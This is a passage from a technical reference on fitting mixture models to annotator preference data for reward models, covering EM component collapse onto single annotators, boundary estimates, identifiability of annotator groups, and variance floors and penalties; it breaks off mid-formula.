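EM may not fit a few people exactly, even when a component could. In exact arithmetic, every component keeps some responsibility for every annotator, so the people who disagree with a component always have some influence on its fit. But the responsibilities can fall fast enough that this influence doesn't prevent a collapse.

Suppose 30 annotators judge the same 50 pairs, and one existing group gives each person's choices a typical probability of 0.7. A spare component has a share of 1/30 and happens to favour the answer Eva chose in each pair, by a reward difference of 1. The other 29 annotators each agree with Eva on 40 pairs and disagree on ten. For simplicity, the existing group stays fixed and the spare component has the same size of reward difference in all 50 pairs.

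In the first E-step, Eva's responsibility for the spare component is only 0.23, but everyone else's is about 0.00001. The M-step therefore counts Eva's labels about 17,000 times as heavily as any other person's and raises the reward difference from 1 to 8. Each disagreement with Eva now lowers the log-likelihood by eight units instead of one. The next two rounds raise the difference to 65 and then 634. In the fourth round, the other annotators' responsibilities are too small for a computer to store, so the M-step fits only Eva's labels.

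This collapse is self-reinforcing, like the one Archambeau and colleagues described for Gaussian components, but here the total gain is finite. The log-likelihood ends up 13.4 higher than with the single group, and further growth in the reward difference adds nothing. If the M-step is a short training run instead of an exact solution, the reward difference grows much more slowly, and the component may still look moderate when the analyst stops the fit.

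### When an exact group raises the likelihood

Even a component that fits its members perfectly lowers the likelihood of the other groups' data, because the shares add up to 1 and its share has to come from those groups. The break-even inequality below compares this loss with the gain from the better fit. It is this reference's own derivation, not a published result.

Let N annotators make m comparisons each. To any fitted mixture, we add a component that predicts every choice made by a fraction w of the annotators with probability 1. We give this component the share w and multiply the old shares by 1 − w. Let p be the geometric mean of the probabilities that the old fit gives to these annotators' choices, so that it typically gives the whole record of one of them a probability of p^m.

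For each of the Nw members, the probability of the record changes from p^m to w, the new component's share times 1. The log-likelihood changes by m ln(1/p) − ln(1/w), where ln is the natural logarithm. For each of the N(1 − w) others, the old components now have slightly smaller shares, which costs ln(1/(1 − w)). Adding these up gives

change in log-likelihood = N × [ w · m ln(1/p) − H(w) ],

where H(w) = w ln(1/w) + (1 − w) ln(1/(1 − w)).

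H(w) is the entropy of the split between members and others, measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Dividing by w shows that the new group raises the likelihood when

m ln(1/p) > H(w)/w.

The left side is each member's gain. The right side is the loss per member from setting aside a share for the group, which is close to ln(1/w) + 1 when the group is small.

The derivation rests on four assumptions:

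- The component can fit its members exactly, which requires separation.
- The mixture has a component to spare. If the analyst fixed K and every component is already useful, the loss from giving one up has to come off the gain.
- The old groups keep their reward functions.
- The calculation ignores whatever probability the old components still give to the members' choices, and whatever the new one gives to other people's.

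Relaxing either of the last two could only raise the likelihood further, so a group that satisfies the inequality always raises it. A group that narrowly fails the inequality can still raise the likelihood slightly if the new component has only part of the responsibility for the group's members. This is possible if m ln(1/p) exceeds ln(1/w), provided that the old fit predicts all members about equally well and the new component predicts nobody else.

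The first example is a small study with 30 annotators, 50 labels each and p = 0.7, the same numbers as in Eva's case. A one-person group has w = 1/30. Creating it adds 50 × ln(1/0.7) = 17.8 to the log-likelihood and subtracts 4.4, for a net increase of 13.4. A second and a third such group would also raise the log-likelihood. If all 30 annotators had their own exact groups, it would be −102, compared with −535 for the single group, so maximizing the likelihood would never stop an analyst from adding groups here.

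Aouad and colleagues simulated a population of 4,000 annotators with five comparisons each. If p = 0.5, the existing fit predicts the person no better than a coin toss. A one-person group then gains 5 × ln 2 = 3.5 but loses 9.3, which is a net loss. It also fails the weaker condition, because 3.5 is less than ln 4,000 = 8.3. To break even, the group would have to contain about 8% of the annotators, or roughly 330 people, and predict all their choices perfectly.

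The number of comparisons per person matters much more than the number of people, because the cost grows only with the logarithm of N. The table gives the smallest number of comparisons per annotator at which an exact one-person group satisfies the inequality:

| Typical probability p under the existing fit | 30 annotators | 300 annotators | 4,000 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 10 | 14 |
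| 0.7 | 13 | 19 | 27 |
| 0.9 | 42 | 64 | 89 |

In realistic experiments, a one-person group can either raise or lower the likelihood. Chidambaram and colleagues had 1,500 training annotators with 32 choices each. With that many annotators, a one-person group lowers the log-likelihood by 8.3 before counting any gain from fitting that person's choices better. The gain would exceed this penalty for anyone whose choices had a typical probability below 0.77. The researchers' single DPO model had an average margin of 0.61 for British annotators on test questions, which implies a typical probability of at most σ(0.61) = 0.65. (The figure was probably somewhat higher on the training questions.) This does not show that EM-DPO produced a collapsed group, but such a group would not have lowered the likelihood.

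A real minority also satisfies the inequality if its members are predictable enough. Satisfying it is therefore evidence only that creating the group raises the likelihood, not that the group exists.

### Hard assignment removes the cost

The term H(w)/w comes entirely from the shares, so the right side of the inequality is zero under hard assignment without shares, as in MaxMin-RLHF. Adding any exact group then improves the fit, even if the group is a single annotator whose five comparisons the old fit already predicted with a typical probability of 0.9.

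In the 4,000-person case, nothing in mixture EM would favour one-person groups. But Aouad and colleagues ran MaxMin-RLHF on data of that size, and nothing in its objective would have penalised such groups. The objective doesn't favour small groups as such, since fitting 50 people exactly raises it more than fitting one, but small groups are the easiest to fit exactly. They also tend to last, because once a component matches one person's record with near certainty, it gives almost zero probability to any record that differs on a single comparison, so nobody else is assigned to it.

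Hard assignment can keep the penalty if it accounts for the groups' estimated shares. *Spectral Clustering with Likelihood Refinement for High-dimensional Latent Class Recovery* (Lyu and Gu, 2025) compares hard assignment without shares with classification EM, which adds the logarithm of a group's estimated share to the score before placing each person. When a group splits off from a single pooled group, classification EM restores the penalty of N × H(w) exactly, which in Eva's case would again be 4.4.

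Lyu and Gu prove that, after a good starting assignment, one round of either version has the same error rate in placing people when there are many people and many questions. Their proof assumes that no group is smaller than some fixed fraction of an equal split. They warn that without this assumption, rare groups "could be statistically indistinguishable and computationally unstable to estimate", and the two versions may perform differently. Leaving out the shares therefore matters mainly for small groups, which are the most likely to be collapsed.

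In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran into the same weakness when sorting users by their good/bad labels for short recordings of robot movement. Their hard assignment includes a weight for each cluster, but the weights stay fixed, and if they are equal they cancel. Kim and colleagues call the usual retraining step brittle because a cluster that temporarily has few users learns from a small and possibly biased set of labels, overfits, and can then destabilize the next assignment. They therefore give every user a small weight in every cluster.

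### Answer probabilities of exactly 0 or 1

Social scientists encountered boundary solutions, in which an estimated probability is exactly 0 or 1, long before reward models existed. In latent class analysis, which Paul Lazarsfeld introduced in the 1950s, everyone answers the same questions, and each hidden group has its own probability of answering yes to each one. The method suits feedback data in which all annotators judge the same pairs, with "prefers answer A" counted as a yes. The M-step estimates each probability as a weighted fraction of yes answers, so the estimate is 0 or 1 if everyone who counts towards a group gave the same answer.

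In the published discussion of the original EM paper, Stephen Fienberg warned that the likelihood equations may have no solution inside the allowed range of the parameters. In *Maximum likelihood estimation of the Latent Class Model through model boundary decomposition*, Allman, Baños Cervantes and colleagues (2017) measured how common this is for two groups and three yes/no questions, a case small enough to solve exactly. In their simulations, the best fit lay on the boundary of the allowed range for the overwhelming majority of datasets. In some settings this happened with high probability even when the true parameters were well inside the range.

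Two groups cannot reproduce every pattern of answers. In a two-group model, the covariance between the answers to questions i and j is s₁s₂δᵢδⱼ, where s₁ and s₂ are the shares and δᵢ is the difference between the groups' probabilities of answering yes to question i. For any three questions, the product of the three pairwise covariances is therefore never negative. A sample violates this rule if the answers to questions 1 and 2 are positively associated, as are those to 2 and 3, but those to 1 and 3 are negatively associated. Weak associations can easily have such signs by chance. The likelihood has a single peak at the observed frequencies. If the model cannot produce those frequencies, its best fit lies on the edge of the set of frequencies it can produce.

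Allman and colleagues describe one kind of edge where one group answers yes to some question with probability 1 and the other group with probability 0. Everyone who said yes to that question is then in one group, and everyone who said no is in the other. An analyst might describe these groups as two types of annotator, although the split only reflects the answers to one question. Adding groups and answer options may not make the model flexible enough to avoid the edge. For three groups and three questions with three, three and two possible answers, Allman and colleagues estimate that the model covers only about 0.019% of all possible tables of frequencies.

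An estimate of exactly 0 or 1 may have very little evidence behind it. In an exercise from Statistical Innovations, which makes the latent class program Latent GOLD, users refit a three-group model without the program's default priors, which keep estimates away from these boundaries. The program then warns of two boundary solutions, but the measure of misfit improves only from 22.09 to 21.89, equivalent to about 0.1 units of log-likelihood. Probabilities at the boundary therefore fit the data barely better than probabilities slightly inside it.

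If EM's starting probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1, its estimates can approach 0 or 1 but don't reach them unless the whole sample gave the same answer to a question or the computer rounds the estimate. Once a probability equals 0, it stays 0. Suppose a group's probability of a yes to some question is 0. In the next E-step, the group has zero responsibility for everyone who answered yes, even someone who agrees with it on 49 of 50 questions. The M-step then averages only over people who answered no, so the estimate is 0 again. This is one reason to draw starting probabilities at random from between 1/4 and 3/4, as Carreira-Perpiñán and Renals did.

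### Error rates in Dawid and Skene's model

The same lock occurs in the standard model of annotator mistakes. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often different observers make errors in patient records when nobody knows the true answers. The model sorts items, rather than annotators, into hidden categories. In AI feedback, an item might be an answer whose true category is harmful or harmless. Each annotator w has a table of rates e^w[k, c], the probability that w gives label k to an item whose true category is c.

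Toloka's *DawidSkene* documentation describes the two steps of EM. The E-step computes the probability of each true category for every item. For category c, this probability is proportional to the frequency of c times the product of e^w[k, c] over the labels the item received, where e^w[k, c] is the current estimate of how often annotator w labels items in category c as k. The M-step re-estimates e^w[k, c] as the fraction of items in category c that annotator w labelled k, weighting each item by its probability of belonging to c.

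Suppose Ana's estimated rate of calling a harmful answer harmless is 0. Whenever Ana labels an answer harmless, the product for "harmful" contains a zero, so the E-step gives "harmful" a probability of 0. In the M-step, the answers Ana labelled harmless add nothing to the count of harmful answers Ana missed, so the estimated rate stays at 0 in this and every later round.

A rate of zero also lets Ana overrule the other annotators. Suppose harmful and harmless answers are equally common, and nine other annotators, each wrong 10% of the time, call an answer harmful while Ana calls it harmless. If Ana's estimated rate of calling harmful answers harmless is 0, the model gives "harmless" a probability of 100%. If that rate were 1%, and Ana recognized 90% of harmless answers, the model would give "harmful" a probability above 99.9999%.

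Such a zero can result from very few labels. An annotator who misses 30% of harmful answers has a 34% chance of catching all of the first three, and if those are the only harmful answers on record for that annotator, the estimated miss rate is 0. Dawid and Skene used maximum likelihood, as the manual for the statistics program Stan points out, so nothing in their method keeps an estimated rate above zero when an annotator's labels contain no mistakes.

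## Checking whether the data can reveal groups at all

A fit can fail to reveal the true groups even when no component collapses. Several group structures may predict the observed choices equally well, in which case the likelihood can't distinguish the one EM returned from the others. Parameters are identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine them uniquely, apart from the order of the groups. If they are not identifiable, adding annotators or using a better algorithm will not solve the problem.

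### Two opposite halves

Suppose every annotator chooses once between a detailed answer and a brief one, and half choose the detailed one. This could happen because nobody cares about detail, or because half the annotators want it and the other half dislike it just as strongly. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that such data cannot distinguish these cases, however many annotators take part.

Their proof uses rewards that are linear in an answer's features, with a list of weights β for each annotator. Half the population has weights β and the other half has −β. If the reward difference between two answers is z for the first half, it is −z for the second, and the first answer wins with probability

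½ σ(z) + ½ σ(−z) = ½,

because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). The result is the same for every pair of answers and every β, including β = 0, which describes a population of indifferent people.

EM gives no warning of this. If it starts on such data with two equal groups that pick the detailed answer with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, everyone who chose the detailed answer gets a responsibility of 0.6 for group 1, and everyone else gets 0.4. The M-step then returns the same probabilities, so EM converges after one round. If it had started at 0.9 and 0.1, it would have stayed there, with exactly the same likelihood. An analyst who always uses the same starting values will get the same groups every time and may mistake that for stability.

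Uneven splits are ambiguous too. By the same algebra, a population in which 60% have weights β and 40% have −β produces the same choice probabilities as one in which 20% have weights β and 80% are indifferent. The same data could therefore be fitted with either a large minority with opposite tastes or an indifferent majority.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that anonymous choices are not enough to learn even the average reward of a mixed population.

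### Linking labels by annotator

Annotator identifiers can distinguish a population split into halves with opposite preferences from one in which everyone is indifferent. Suppose each half makes the choice it favours with probability 0.9. Two choices by the same person agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, whichever half the person belongs to. For an indifferent annotator, the probability is 0.5. Choices by two different people agree half the time in both populations, so an analyst can tell the populations apart only by knowing which labels came from the same person.

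When preferences are this strong, a small study is enough. Among 30 annotators with two choices each, about 25 would make the same choice twice in the divided population and about 15 in the indifferent one, a gap of 3.5 standard errors. Detecting weaker preferences takes far more data. If each half makes its favoured choice with probability 0.6, agreement is only 52%, and about 2,500 people with two choices each are needed for that rate to be two standard errors above 50%. Because ten choices form 45 pairs, about 56 people with ten choices each would give the same precision with 560 labels instead of 5,000.

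Even with identifiers, the choices may not show which of two opposed groups to trust. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Finding the Signal in the Spam* that Crowd-BT, a 2013 model of comparisons by crowdworkers, is in effect a mixture of one set of rewards and its exact opposite. Their own model multiplies shared reward differences by a competency for each worker, which is 1 for an ideal annotator, 0 for a random clicker and −1 for an adversary. Reversing the sign of every reward and every competency leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. Identifying the adversaries therefore requires information beyond the choices, such as the test questions with known answers that Crowd-BT needs for its starting values. The same labels could also come from two honest groups with opposite values.

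### Lasting differences or forced choices

Disagreement can also arise because the interface makes people choose when they have no preference. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, analyse this with three quantities for each pair of answers:

- μ is the average preference, from −1 (everyone picks B) to 1 (everyone picks A).
- τ is the lasting disagreement, meaning the variance between annotators in their own average preference.
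- α is the fraction of responses that would have been a tie, a refusal or an abstention if the interface had allowed it.

Saravanan and colleagues assume that people without a preference toss a fair coin, which is the most favourable case for forced choices. Even then, anonymous choices determine only μ. If 70% of choices favour answer A, μ is 0.4. This could happen because everyone picks A with probability 0.7, because 70% of people always pick A and 30% always pick B, or because 40% firmly prefer A and the other 60% toss coins. They prove that the data are compatible with every combination of α and τ that satisfies α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

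Asking the same annotators the same question twice identifies τ. The rate at which different people disagree, minus the rate at which one person contradicts their own earlier answer, equals τ/2. For the two halves above, that is 50% − 18% = 32%, so τ is 0.64. Letting annotators abstain identifies α. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues tested a rule for deciding whether to average out the disagreement, personalize the model or ask for more information. The rule performed near chance with anonymous choices alone, and it reliably identified all three cases only when it had both repeated questions and abstentions.

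The formula for τ assumes that the two answers are independent once we know the annotator, so someone who remembers the first answer and repeats it would look like someone with a lasting preference. Real lasting differences between annotators may also come from how they interpret the instructions rather than from their values.

### One choice among three answers

One choice per annotator can be enough if each annotator chooses among three answers. Suppose half the annotators give the three answers rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give them −2, 0 and 2. With more than two answers, the Bradley-Terry formula generalizes to choice probabilities proportional to e^reward. The first half therefore picks the answers 87%, 12% and 2% of the time, and the second half does the reverse. Together they pick them 44%, 12% and 44% of the time, whereas indifferent people would pick each a third of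 the time. The middle answer reveals the division because few people with strong preferences choose it.

Chidambaram and colleagues restate a general theorem of this kind, which Fox and colleagues proved in 2012. With infinitely many annotators and one choice each, the whole distribution of weights β is identifiable under these conditions:

- Everyone chooses among at least three answers.
- The answers' features vary freely in all directions around zero.
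- An annotator's weights are independent of the features of the answers that person sees.
- The distribution of weights has no extremely heavy tails. (Formally, its moments satisfy Carleman's condition.)

The theorem also assumes that rewards are linear in known features and that the choice formula is correct. Chidambaram and colleagues leave more general rewards as an open question. The independence condition can easily fail, for example when annotators write their own prompts or when a company sends medical questions only to doctors.

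Their other positive result is that choices between two answers can determine an annotator's β if we know the probabilities of that annotator's choices on enough different pairs. Each log-odds gives one linear equation for β, and the solution is unique if the feature differences have full rank, which requires at least as many pairs as features. For a linear reward on the 4,096 features of Mistral 7B, that means at least 4,096 suitably varied pairs per person. In practice we don't know the probabilities either, because each real choice is only one noisy draw. Chidambaram and colleagues consider this unrealistic for rich reward models.

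When there are finitely many groups, each person needs to provide fewer labels, because labels can be pooled within a group. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2015) studies r equally large groups of users who compare random pairs from a fixed list of items. When the numbers of users and items are similar, about r² comparisons per user, times logarithmic factors, are enough to place almost everyone in the correct group. The proof assumes that each group's scores are drawn independently at random, which tends to make the groups very different. It also assumes equal group sizes, so the result doesn't cover small minorities.

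### The personality-phrase experiment

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the advantage of three options with MPI, a set of 990 phrases such as "act wild and crazy". Each phrase scores −1, 0 or +1 on one of five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They defined three personalities by their weights on these traits, in that order:

- P1 has weights (3, 0, 2, 0, −2.5) and makes up 30% of the population.
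- P2 has exactly the opposite weights and also makes up 30%.
- P3 has weights (0, 2, 0, 2, 0) and makes up 40%.

Every simulated annotator made one choice, either between two phrases (binary) or among three (ternary). The instruction was one of 50 paraphrases of "Choose the option that resonates most with your personality". The table gives each method's accuracy in percent:

| Method | P1 | P2 | P3 |
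|---|---|---|---|
| Single DPO model | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |
| K-means, then DPO, binary | 54.4 | 54.7 | 58.4 |
| K-means, then DPO, ternary | 56.0 | 56.2 | 59.1 |
| EM-DPO, binary | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| EM-DPO, ternary | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| DPO on true personalities | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

Ternary choices raised EM-DPO's accuracy by 6.9 points for P1 and 3.4 for P2, but lowered it by 1.7 for P3. The single model did better on P3 than any method that had to find the groups itself, because P1 and P2 have opposite preferences that cancel out in binary data. The population then looks exactly like one in which 40% are P3 and 60% are indifferent, so a single model has only P3's preferences to learn.

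The experiment supports the theory only weakly. If the sampling error is about three points, as in the test with national opinions, only the gain for P1 is much larger than the noise. A choice among three phrases also contains more information than a choice between two, which could explain some of the improvement. For P1 and P2, ternary EM-DPO remains 18 to 19 points behind the models trained on the true labels. Identifiability means that unlimited data would determine the groups, but EM may still miss them in a real dataset.

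### Mixtures of Bradley-Terry models

The opposite halves are an exception among mixtures of two groups. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, consider anonymous comparisons among a fixed list of answers, where each group has its own free reward for each answer. They prove that mixtures of two such Bradley-Terry models are generically identifiable if there are at least five answers and every pair is compared. "Generically" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of parameters, so parameters drawn from a continuous distribution would almost surely avoid them.

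Four answers are too few because they give seven unknowns but only six equations. The unknowns are three free rewards for each of the two groups, plus the share, and each pair of answers gives one equation. Five answers give nine unknowns and ten equations. Having enough equations does not guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang and colleagues checked one five-answer example by computer and used algebraic geometry to extend the result to almost all others.

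They also give a family of exceptions. In one population, half the annotators give answers 1 and 2 a reward of c, the other half give both −c, and everyone gives the remaining answers 0. In another population, half give answer 1 a reward of c and answer 2 a reward of −c, the other half do the reverse, and everyone again gives the remaining answers 0. For any c, every comparison splits 50–50 in both populations, so we cannot tell whether people who like answer 1 also like answer 2 or dislike it.

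Real groups will rarely be exact opposites, but groups that are nearly opposite cause almost the same problem. If half the annotators have a reward difference of 1 on some pair and the other half have −0.9, the first answer wins 51% of the time. That pair would need about 10,000 labels for 51% to be two standard errors above 50%.

Zhang and colleagues cover only two groups, and Fang and colleagues report that many questions about such mixtures remain open. More is known about full rankings under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry by treating a ranking as repeated choices of the best remaining answer. Fang and colleagues summarize results showing that if everyone ranks the same ten answers, mixtures of up to 24 groups are generically identifiable, meaning identifiable for almost all parameter values, though there are exceptions once the mixture has six or more groups.

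Simulations give some idea of what happens with more groups and finite data. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) generated comparisons from known mixtures of Bradley-Terry models and tried to recover the parameters. Recovery succeeded in most settings but failed when noise dominated or when there were many groups with highly correlated scores. Correlated scores are a realistic worry for AI feedback, since groups that disagree about tone or politics may still agree that correct answers are better than wrong ones.

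### Comparisons that show the relevant contrast

Many labels from one annotator don't help if none of them bears on the preference in question. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, state this condition precisely for a model that gives each annotator one parameter for bias towards a declared attribute, such as length. If an annotator never compared a long answer with a short one, their labels give no information about their length bias.

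The condition also requires overlap between annotators. Two annotators are linked if they both judged the same long–short comparison. If these links connect all the annotators, directly or through others, the choices determine the difference in bias between any two of them. Without shared comparisons, a strong liking for length and a high reward for that particular long answer would explain the same choice equally well. If the annotators form several unconnected sets, only differences within each set are identifiable.

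The average length bias is never identifiable, even when everyone is connected. Raising every annotator's liking for length by one unit and lowering the reward of every long answer by one unit changes no choice probability, so we can't tell from the labels whether long answers are better or all annotators are biased towards them. Ferrara and colleagues treat choosing between these explanations as a normative decision for the developer. Separation can also occur here if an annotator picks the longer answer in every long–short comparison.

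### Checks to run before fitting

If the dataset has no annotator identifiers and every label is a choice between two answers, an analyst should not report groups of people. Any groups would depend on the assumed form of the model, and even under that form, quite different groups might give a likelihood at least as high. Where identifiers exist, it is worth checking that each one stands for a single person, since several workers may share an account.

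The next thing to examine is the number of labels per annotator, including how many annotators have only one or two. How many labels are enough depends on how different the groups are. Suppose two equal groups pick the detailed answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Assigning each annotator to a group by the majority of three labels is then wrong 3% of the time. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, using the majority of 25 labels is still wrong 15% of the time.

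Analysts can also test for lasting differences between annotators before fitting a mixture. For a suspected contrast such as length, they can measure how often two choices by the same person go the same way, then shuffle the labels on each pair among the people who judged it and measure again. Shuffling preserves the split on every pair but removes any consistency in one person's choices. If agreement in the original data is no higher than in the shuffled data, the data contain no evidence of lasting differences on that contrast.

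For each contrast of interest, assessing overlap means counting the relevant comparisons each annotator judged and checking whether shared comparisons connect the annotators. MultiPref is well suited to this because it is one of the few public preference datasets with annotator identifiers. It has 227 annotators, four per comparison. After Ferrara and colleagues removed ties, it had 30,847 judgements on 10,461 comparisons, or about 136 judgements per annotator. The content of the comparisons also matters, because rewards are comparable only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect, as *ResponseRank* (2025) notes. If annotators compared poems only with other poems, no data support a group's fitted preference for poems over essays.

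Finally, the analyst should compare the number of labels from the smallest group of interest with the number of parameters fitted for each group. In the EM-DPO experiment with national opinions, British annotators made about 7,200 choices, fewer than the roughly 8,000 random choices that a linear head on Mistral 7B could fit exactly. The annotators shared questions, however, which makes an exact fit harder. When labels are this scarce, limiting each group's reward to a few declared features leaves far fewer parameters to identify.

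## Setting up the fit so that groups do not collapse

Most remedies for collapse keep a component's estimates finite. Far fewer stop it from describing a single annotator.

### Restarts and starting values

The first remedy is to run EM from many random starting points, discard every run in which a component's variance falls below a small threshold, and keep the remaining run with the highest likelihood. This requires no change to the model or its formulas. If the data contain several numbers per annotator, the threshold applies to the smallest eigenvalue of each covariance matrix.

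Discarding the runs with the highest likelihood is reasonable because a group can make the likelihood infinite by collapsing onto any data point, so an infinite likelihood carries no information about the annotators. The threshold may still miss spurious maxima.

Restarts take a lot of computing time when few of them find a good solution. A 95% chance of at least one success takes 14 starts if one in five succeeds, and 299 if only one in a hundred does. Kuang and Ooi (2025) report in *Incremental Seeded EM Algorithm for Clusterwise Linear Regression* that, in their earlier large comparison of methods for fitting mixtures of regressions, computing time grew exponentially with multiple restarts while the rate of correct convergence improved very slowly. For reward models, even 14 starts may be too many. The EM-DPO experiment with national opinions fitted four groups in five rounds, which takes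 20 DPO training runs from a single start, so 14 starts would take 280.

Better starting points can reduce the number of runs needed, but elaborate ways of choosing them may not be worth the effort. In Kuang and Ooi's comparison, complex procedures often did worse than K-means, and K-means did no better than random starts when the groups were close together. For yes/no answers, Lyu and Gu start from spectral clustering, which compresses each person's answers to K numbers and runs K-means on those. In their simulations, EM from this start did best with many people and few questions, but one or more rounds of hard assignment from the same start did better in most other settings.

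Another option is to slow EM down. *Degeneracy of the EM algorithm for the MLE of multivariate Gaussian mixtures* proposes limiting how much each eigenvalue can change between rounds, because sudden drops are most dangerous in the early rounds, when the estimates are still far from a good solution. This limit requires no advance knowledge of the groups' spreads, but it does not remove the singular solutions. A variance that can fall by at most 20% per round can still fall more than tenfold in 11 rounds.

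### Floors and ratio limits

A floor changes one line of the M-step. For a given component, let R be the sum of the annotators' responsibilities, and let S be the sum of their squared distances from the component's mean, weighted by responsibility. Ordinary EM sets the variance to S/R. With a floor f on the spread, the update becomes

σ² = max( S/R, f² ).

No component's density can then exceed 0.4/f, so the likelihood has a finite maximum.

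We can fit the harshness scores −1.2, −0.7, −0.3, 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 3.0 again, this time with a floor of 0.1 on the spread. When component 1 shrinks onto the score 3.0, its spread stops at 0.1 and the total log-likelihood stops at −7.81 instead of going to infinity. But component 1 still has a responsibility of 0.99997 for the score 3.0 and almost none for the others, so the next M-step returns the same values. The one-point group is now a stable solution, with a higher log-likelihood than the −11.61 of a single bell curve. It is also harder to notice because the software no longer divides by zero.

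The reported log-likelihood now depends on the floor. A floor of 0.01 would give −5.51. By default, the Python library scikit-learn adds 0.000001 to every variance, which is equivalent to a floor of about 0.001 and gives −3.21. Raising the floor doesn't solve the problem either. A floor of 1 forces component 2 to be wider than its six scores, whose spread is 0.69, yet two components centred as before still reach −10.7. A suitable floor also depends on the units, so 0.1 may suit these scores but would do almost nothing on a 0–100 scale.

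Hathaway's limit, from 1985, avoids the dependence on units by restricting the ratio of the spreads:

σⱼ / σₖ ≥ c for every pair of components j and k,

where the analyst chooses c between 0 and 1. One component can then shrink to zero only if all the others do too, which would make the likelihood of the remaining scores collapse. At c = 1, all the spreads are equal. Hathaway proved that the estimates approach the true values as the data grow, provided that the true spreads satisfy the limit.

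With c = 0.25, the seven scores still produce a one-point group, now with a spread of 0.16. Hathaway's version of EM also sets a minimum share for each component, to keep the calculation numerically stable. This doesn't prevent the one-point group here, because a minimum of 20% lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.08, and one annotator out of seven then counts as a fifth of the population.

If c is too high, the limit rules out real groups. One group of annotators might agree closely about harshness while another varies widely. Ridolfi and Idier tested such a case, with true spreads of 0.1 and 3 and c = 0.25. The true values violate the limit, so the estimates stay biased no matter how much data the analyst collects.

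### Penalties on the variance

A penalty makes small variances increasingly costly instead of forbidding them. Ridolfi and Idier subtract the following amount from the log-likelihood, using positive constants α and β that the analyst chooses:

Σₖ ( α/σₖ² + 2β log σₖ ).

As a spread goes to zero, the term α/σ² grows much faster than the log-likelihood can, so the penalized likelihood falls to zero at exactly the points where the ordinary likelihood is infinite. The M-step needs only a small change:

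σ² = (S + 2α) / (R + 2β).

This update is the one EM would make if each component contained 2β extra annotators whose squared distances from its mean added up to 2α. It takes no longer to compute than the ordinary update.

In Ridolfi and Idier's simulations of 400 datasets, ordinary EM collapsed three times. With the penalty set to α = β = 0.4, the smallest estimated variance was 0.187, compared with 0.229 under Hathaway's limit. The penalty introduces bias if a true variance is very small, but its influence fades as the data grow. Ridolfi and Idier cite a proof by Ciuperca and colleagues that the penalized estimates converge to the true values and, in large samples, are as precise as maximum likelihood estimates can be.

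The constants must match the scale of the data. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2008) ensure this by setting β to a number that shrinks as the sample grows, such as 1/N for N annotators, and α to β times the variance of the whole dataset. Fraley and Raftery's R package mclust offers a similar prior, whose scale depends on the variance of the data and the number of groups.

None of these penalties removes the one-point group from the seven scores:

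| Remedy | Spread of the one-point group | Spread of the other group | Log-likelihood (without penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.69 | −7.8 |
| Ratio limit, c = 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.64 | −8.3 |
| Ridolfi and Idier's penalty, α = β = 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.74 | −9.7 |
| Chen, Tan and Zhang's penalty, β = 1/7 | 0.60 | 0.73 | −9.6 |

Under the penalties, the two groups have almost the same spread. The one-point group's spread comes entirely from the penalty, because a single score has no spread. An analyst who checks for suspiciously small variances would therefore find nothing wrong, and should also check R, the effective number of annotators in the group.

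### Measured collapse rates

Few studies count collapses in large applications. Gulevskaia, Trapeznikov and colleagues (2026) did so in *Hierarchical Exponential—Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction*, which models how long people watch short videos, using data from 282 million viewings on a commercial platform. For each viewing, a neural network predicts a mixture with one component for quick skips and several Gaussian components for longer viewing. The researchers counted a Gaussian as collapsed if its spread was below about a fifth of a second (0.001 on a scale where 1 stands for 180 seconds).

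They compared an existing network with their own version, which starts with evenly spaced means and moderate spreads and models skipping separately. They also tested their version with a variance penalty. The table gives the percentage of predicted Gaussians that had collapsed:

| Model | 3 Gaussians | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing network | 9.0 | 9.7 | 12.2 | 12.7 |
| New version | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.1 | 47.9 |
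| New version with variance penalty | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The new design prevented collapse only in small mixtures. With 12 Gaussians, it did much worse than the existing network unless it had the penalty. The penalty barely changed accuracy. With three Gaussians, the probability of ranking two viewings in the right order fell from 0.7188 to 0.7179, and with 12 it rose slightly. The existing network already had a term that rewards even shares, but Gulevskaia and colleagues point out that such a term keeps components active without controlling their variances.

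These rates don't carry over directly to annotator groups. The network predicts a new spread for every viewing and learns by gradient descent, not EM. The penalty is also weaker than it may appear. For each component it is

½ ( σ²/s² − log(σ²/s²) − 1 ),

where s² is the variance of watch times for videos of similar length. The training objective averages this over components and multiplies it by 0.1. As σ goes to zero, the penalty grows only as log(1/σ), the same rate as the gain in log-likelihood. In an ordinary mixture with K components, the likelihood can still go to infinity if a component collapses onto more than a fraction 0.1/K of the data. For the seven scores and two components, that fraction is 5%, and a single score is already 14%. A penalty with a term in 1/σ² doesn't have this weakness.

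### Added observations for choice probabilities

In a latent class model, a prior can keep the answer probabilities away from 0 and 1 by acting like a few extra annotators in every group. For a given pair of answers, if A is the sum of the responsibilities of those who preferred answer A, and R is the sum for everyone who judged the pair, the M-step changes from A/R to

(A + a) / (R + a + b),

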